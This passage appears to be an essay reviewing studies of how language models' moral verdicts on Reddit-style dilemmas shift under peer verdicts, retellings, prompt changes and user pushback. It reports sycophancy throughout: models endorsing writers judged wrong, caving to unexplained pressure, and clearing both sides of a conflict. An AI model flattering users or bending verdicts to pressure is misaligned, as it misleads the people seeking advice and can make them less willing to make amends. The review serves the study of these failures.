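Turn order is clearly irrelevant to who wronged whom. A bare verdict is a harder case, because the opinion of someone with good judgment is some evidence even without reasons. If there are two possible verdicts and an independent peer is right with probability *q*, the peer's verdict should multiply the odds of that verdict by

*q / (1 − q)*

A peer's answer should multiply the odds that the answer is correct by 1.5 if the peer is right 60% of the time, and by 9 if the peer is right 90% of the time.

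In the Reddit debates, Claude's verdict multiplied the odds of GPT giving the same verdict by about 9 if GPT had not yet answered, but by only about 1.3 if it had. A factor of 9 would make sense if Claude were right 90% of the time, and a factor of 1.3 if it were right 57% of the time. Claude's judgment doesn't get worse because GPT has already answered, so GPT can't be giving it the right weight in both cases. This calculation is rough because the real debates allowed five verdicts, but the gap is large. Even if a peer's verdict counts as evidence, its weight shouldn't depend so much on whether a model has answered before seeing it.

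A model that never changed its verdict would be a bad adviser. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to skip his sister's wedding for an exam, then mentions that she chose the date knowing about the exam. A good adviser should take that into account. Evaluations should therefore measure whether a model changes its verdict more readily for good reasons than for bad ones, not just how often it changes.

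In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tried to measure this in nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models answered two-option factual and moral questions. The researchers then told them, without giving a reason, that experts or most people favoured one option. The table shows how often strong pressure of this kind changed an answer.

| Questions | Wrong answer changed by helpful pressure | Right answer changed by misleading pressure |
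|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan's data don't establish their conclusion that models can't tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure on moral questions. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the answer key 50.3% of the time, about as often as guesses would. If the key is unrelated to a model's own judgments, the model can't tell which pressure is "helpful" and will give in to both kinds about equally often, whatever its abilities. GPT-4o matched the key on 48.6% of the moral questions, which is low enough to suggest a problem with the questions or the key.

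The size of the effect is still informative because it doesn't depend on the answer key. A bare endorsement changed more than a third of the moral answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised both moral rates to about 51%, while telling them to judge independently of outside opinion lowered both to about 17%.

A better test would compare how often a model revises its judgement after being given a relevant new fact, an irrelevant fact or a verdict without reasons, each favouring the same change. This wouldn't require knowing the correct answers. If only the relevant fact has much effect, frequent revision is nothing to worry about.

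### Retelling the same dilemma

The strongest evidence that irrelevant features change verdicts comes from an experiment without debate. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from the forum they used for their debates and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. Some rewrites made surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others changed the narration by removing the forum's usual phrasing or telling the story in the third person. The rest added a short persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

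The researchers also varied the prompt without changing the story. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt, or sent the dilemma with no instructions. The table shows how often each change altered a verdict.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
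| Persuasive cue | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Different narration | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from only 100 posts, which overrepresent the rarer and less stable verdicts. The table therefore exaggerates how much prompts matter compared with retelling the story.

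Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as noise because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of the original posts. But that figure counts any disagreement among three runs, while each edited post was compared with the usual verdict only once. One more run of the original posts would probably have differed from the usual verdict in about 3 to 6% of cases, so even surface edits seem to have had a small effect.

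Telling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, much more than noise did on either count. Someone who describes a friend's quarrel could therefore get a different verdict than the friend would. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of narrator can subtly alter who seems responsible, so some of these changes may not be mistakes.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the researchers repeated an identical prompt, but moving the same instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts. Repeating a question word for word can therefore make a model look much more reliable than it is.

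The test without instructions is closest to how people use a chatbot. When the prompt asked for a verdict first, the models blamed the writer alone in 38.2% of cases. Without instructions, they did so in 9.2%, and often gave supportive, practical advice instead. A language model had to infer verdicts from this advice, and two people who did the same task agreed on only 66.1% of replies, so some of the 55% must be misclassification. The two people agreed on 88.7% of replies when judging whether the reply blamed the writer at all.

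All of these tests used a single turn. Asking only once is risky according to the original argument, and asking in only one way seems at least as risky.

### Easy dilemmas and hard ones

Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the 1,000 most divisive posts for their debates, so their results may exaggerate how unstable models are on ordinary questions. The fragility study partly supports this. It didn't select for disagreement, and verdicts that blamed only the other person changed just 8.9% of the time. Verdicts that blamed nobody were far less stable, although the paper gives their rate of change as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another.

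The objection is less reassuring for people who want advice, who are probably more likely to ask about cases that seem unclear. Rerunning the debates on posts where nearly all the commenters agreed would show how much the selection of posts affects the results. If the models rarely changed their verdicts on those posts, the debate results would apply mainly to difficult cases.

### Pressure from the person asking

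A user can sway some models more easily than another AI can. When Wang and Koch attributed their planted positions to the user, GPT-4o came to prefer them in 44% of trials, compared with 17% when the positions were attributed to another AI. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 61% and 49%. For these older models, debates with other AIs may understate how easily a user could change their verdicts. The source made much less difference to newer models such as GPT-5.4.

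In the same study, models moved more readily toward views close to their own. On a seven-point scale, they typically closed 30 to 50% of the gap when the other view was at most two points away, but only 7 to 24% when it was at least four points away. A user who asks a model to soften its judgment slightly may therefore get more of what they ask for than one who demands a reversal. Several small requests might add up to a large change, but Wang and Koch didn't test this.

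People push back in a minority of real conversations. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and identified those in which people sought personal guidance. It reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kerns reports in *Selling Sycophancy* that users pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations, against a baseline of 15%. The classifier counted giving in to a challenge as sycophancy, so more pushback gave Claude more opportunities to be classified as sycophantic.

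Stating an opinion doesn't always make a model more likely to agree with it. In one post from the fragility study, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but when the post was rewritten to end with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the writer by 1.9 percentage points. Saying that other people had criticised the writer raised it by 4.3 points.

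Users are only partly comparable to debating partners. They can apply similar pressure, and some models respond to it more strongly than to pressure from another AI, but confidence alone can make a user less persuasive.

Questions about images give the clearest evidence that a single turn can hide a model's weakness. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash went along with a user's wrong answer about pathology images about 26% of the time in a single turn and over 85% of the time in a longer exchange. These questions have correct answers, so the increase may be a different size for moral advice. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) argues for a second turn on moral questions too, because the first answer shows the model's position before anyone has objected. But a model may also change its answer when simply asked to reconsider, so the test also needs a version that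 asks it to reconsider without objecting.

### When the user and the model favour different values

*Model vs. User* studied ten-turn conversations in which Gemma 4 31B played the user and Qwen3 14B or one of two sizes of Llama 3.1 played the assistant. Each of the ten scenarios involved a conflict between two values, either self-direction and security or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power. The researchers steered the assistant toward one of the values, by prompting it or altering its internal computations, while the user pushed for the same value or the opposing one.

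To measure the result, they trained a probe, a formula that estimates from a model's internal numbers how strongly it is expressing each value. The score for each turn was

*score = strength of value a − strength of value b*

with both strengths measured in standard deviations. Value *a* was always the one the model favoured without any steering, self-direction in one conflict and universalism in the other.

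When only the user pushed, the assistant usually moved toward the user's value. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the average score favoured the model's preferred value in 39 of 48 cases, whichever side was pushing for it. The paper concludes that the model's bias determines which side wins.

The result could have a simpler explanation, which is that the steering and the user's influence cancelled out. Suppose a model's default score is +0.6, steering adds 0.5 and the user subtracts 0.5. The score would still be +0.6, without the model's bias having overcome anything. Comparing each score with the model's default instead of with zero would better show which side had more influence. Either way, a user whose values differ from the model's would get advice that leans toward the model's values.

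Single-turn tests can miss changes in a model's stated values later in a conversation. In one condition, a prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen's average score was 2.10 in its first reply but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second reply onward. A test of the first reply alone would have suggested that the prompt worked very well. Not every model shifts this way, as the smaller Llama model held steady in the same condition. The probe was only moderately accurate, and the researchers didn't check its scores against human judgments.

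### What flattering advice does to people

Unstable or biased verdicts would matter less if people ignored them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do.

Researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts by people whom Reddit commenters had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. In an example that The Decoder describes, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted commenter said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and faulted the park for not providing bins.

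These models sided with the writer in their first reply, before anyone pushed back. A single-turn test can detect this problem, as long as the experimenter has a human judgment to compare with the model's.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. One version of the model endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma.

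However, participants rated the flattering advice 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The first group trusted the adviser more, but the advice affected both groups' judgments about equally.

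None of these experiments had a neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Some participants in the live conversations may also have done nothing wrong, so for them an apology wasn't necessarily the better outcome. Still, a model's approval or disapproval clearly affected what people intended to do. If rewording a story reverses the model's verdict, it could also change whether the person apologises.

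### Whether advisers behave like debaters

Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their prompts cast the models as debaters, which may encourage them to take firmer positions than they would in everyday use. Deleting the section of the prompt about goals didn't affect how often models changed their verdicts, but the remaining text still described a debate.

Even without a debate, a model can judge a situation differently when advising the person involved than when assessing it independently. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged Reddit posts independently and when replying to the writer. All seven judged the same posts significantly differently in the two roles, and their replies to the writer were generally more agreeable or more noncommittal. A model's verdict in a debate therefore does not reliably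 predict what it would tell the person involved.

Models may change their verdicts more or less often when giving advice than when debating. An experimenter could compare the two rates by showing a model an identically worded objection and attributing it either to another debater or to the person seeking advice. If the rates were similar, the debate results would be much more relevant to advice.

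### Newer models

The evidence that newer models are less sycophantic depends on the test. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which sycophancy had weakened, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three small or mid-sized models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed 0% sycophancy on nearly every simple test of whether they would agree with a user's opinion or retract an answer.

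The same study also gave models each side of a conflict separately. The models cleared both parties in 60 to 80% of cases, even with a prompting method meant to reduce this. That sample had only ten prompts, but the fragility study cites a larger one in which models affirmed both sides in nearly half of Reddit cases. A model that keeps its answer when a user objects may have agreed with the user from the beginning.

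Larger comparisons of recent models also found a lot of sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined first replies from 102 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, and found that every model gave more considerations for the user's side than against it. This imbalance showed no trend over time, and some of it may have been warranted rather than sycophantic.

In longer conversations, *FIGS* (2026) found sycophancy in 26% of cases for Grok 4.6 and 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with six other current models in between. Telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced the rate from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini. But replies also became colder toward users who needed support. Failures of that kind rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini.

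The objection that newer models behave differently therefore holds for simple pushback, but not for sycophancy in general. To find out whether it holds for debates, researchers would need to rerun the Reddit experiment with current models, in both speaking orders.

### One adviser or a panel

The findings on retelling, user pressure and flattery are the most relevant to a single model that advises a person. There is no turn order among models in this case, although a user who gives an opinion before asking for a verdict has in effect spoken first.

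When a panel of models returns a single verdict, turn order, conformity, and the tendency of some groups to accept more harm for the greater good than their members would alone can all directly affect it. The panel may be less exposed to pushback if the user can't reply during the discussion, but a one-sided story can still mislead it because every member reads the same account.

A panel's final verdicts can also make agreement look stronger than it was. Someone who saw only the final verdicts of GPT and Gemini would not know that about a third of their agreements began as disputes.

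Developers could check for most of these problems with a few inexpensive tests.

| Test | Use | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again alone, with the same wording and then with a retelling | Both | The verdict changes although the facts are the same |
| Tell the story from the other person's side | Single adviser | The model clears both people |
| Object without giving a reason, and separately just ask the model to reconsider | Single adviser | The objection causes many more changes |
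| Reverse the speaking order | Panel | The final verdict depends on who spoke first |
| Show peers' verdicts but withhold their reasons | Panel | Models change almost as often as when they see the reasons |

Asking a model the same question two or three times often misses moderate instability. If a model gives a different verdict 20% of the time, three attempts have a 49% chance of revealing it, and ten have an 89% chance. Collecting a panel's opening verdicts before any member reads another's answer avoids order effects in those verdicts and records how much the members disagreed.

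Developers should report that disagreement to the person who asked. For example, they could tell the man at the wedding that two of the panel's three models initially found him at fault, and that the third agreed only after reading the others' answers. He would learn more from this than from a unanimous verdict, but he might not make a better decision. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred advice that took their side, so he might listen only to the model that first cleared him.
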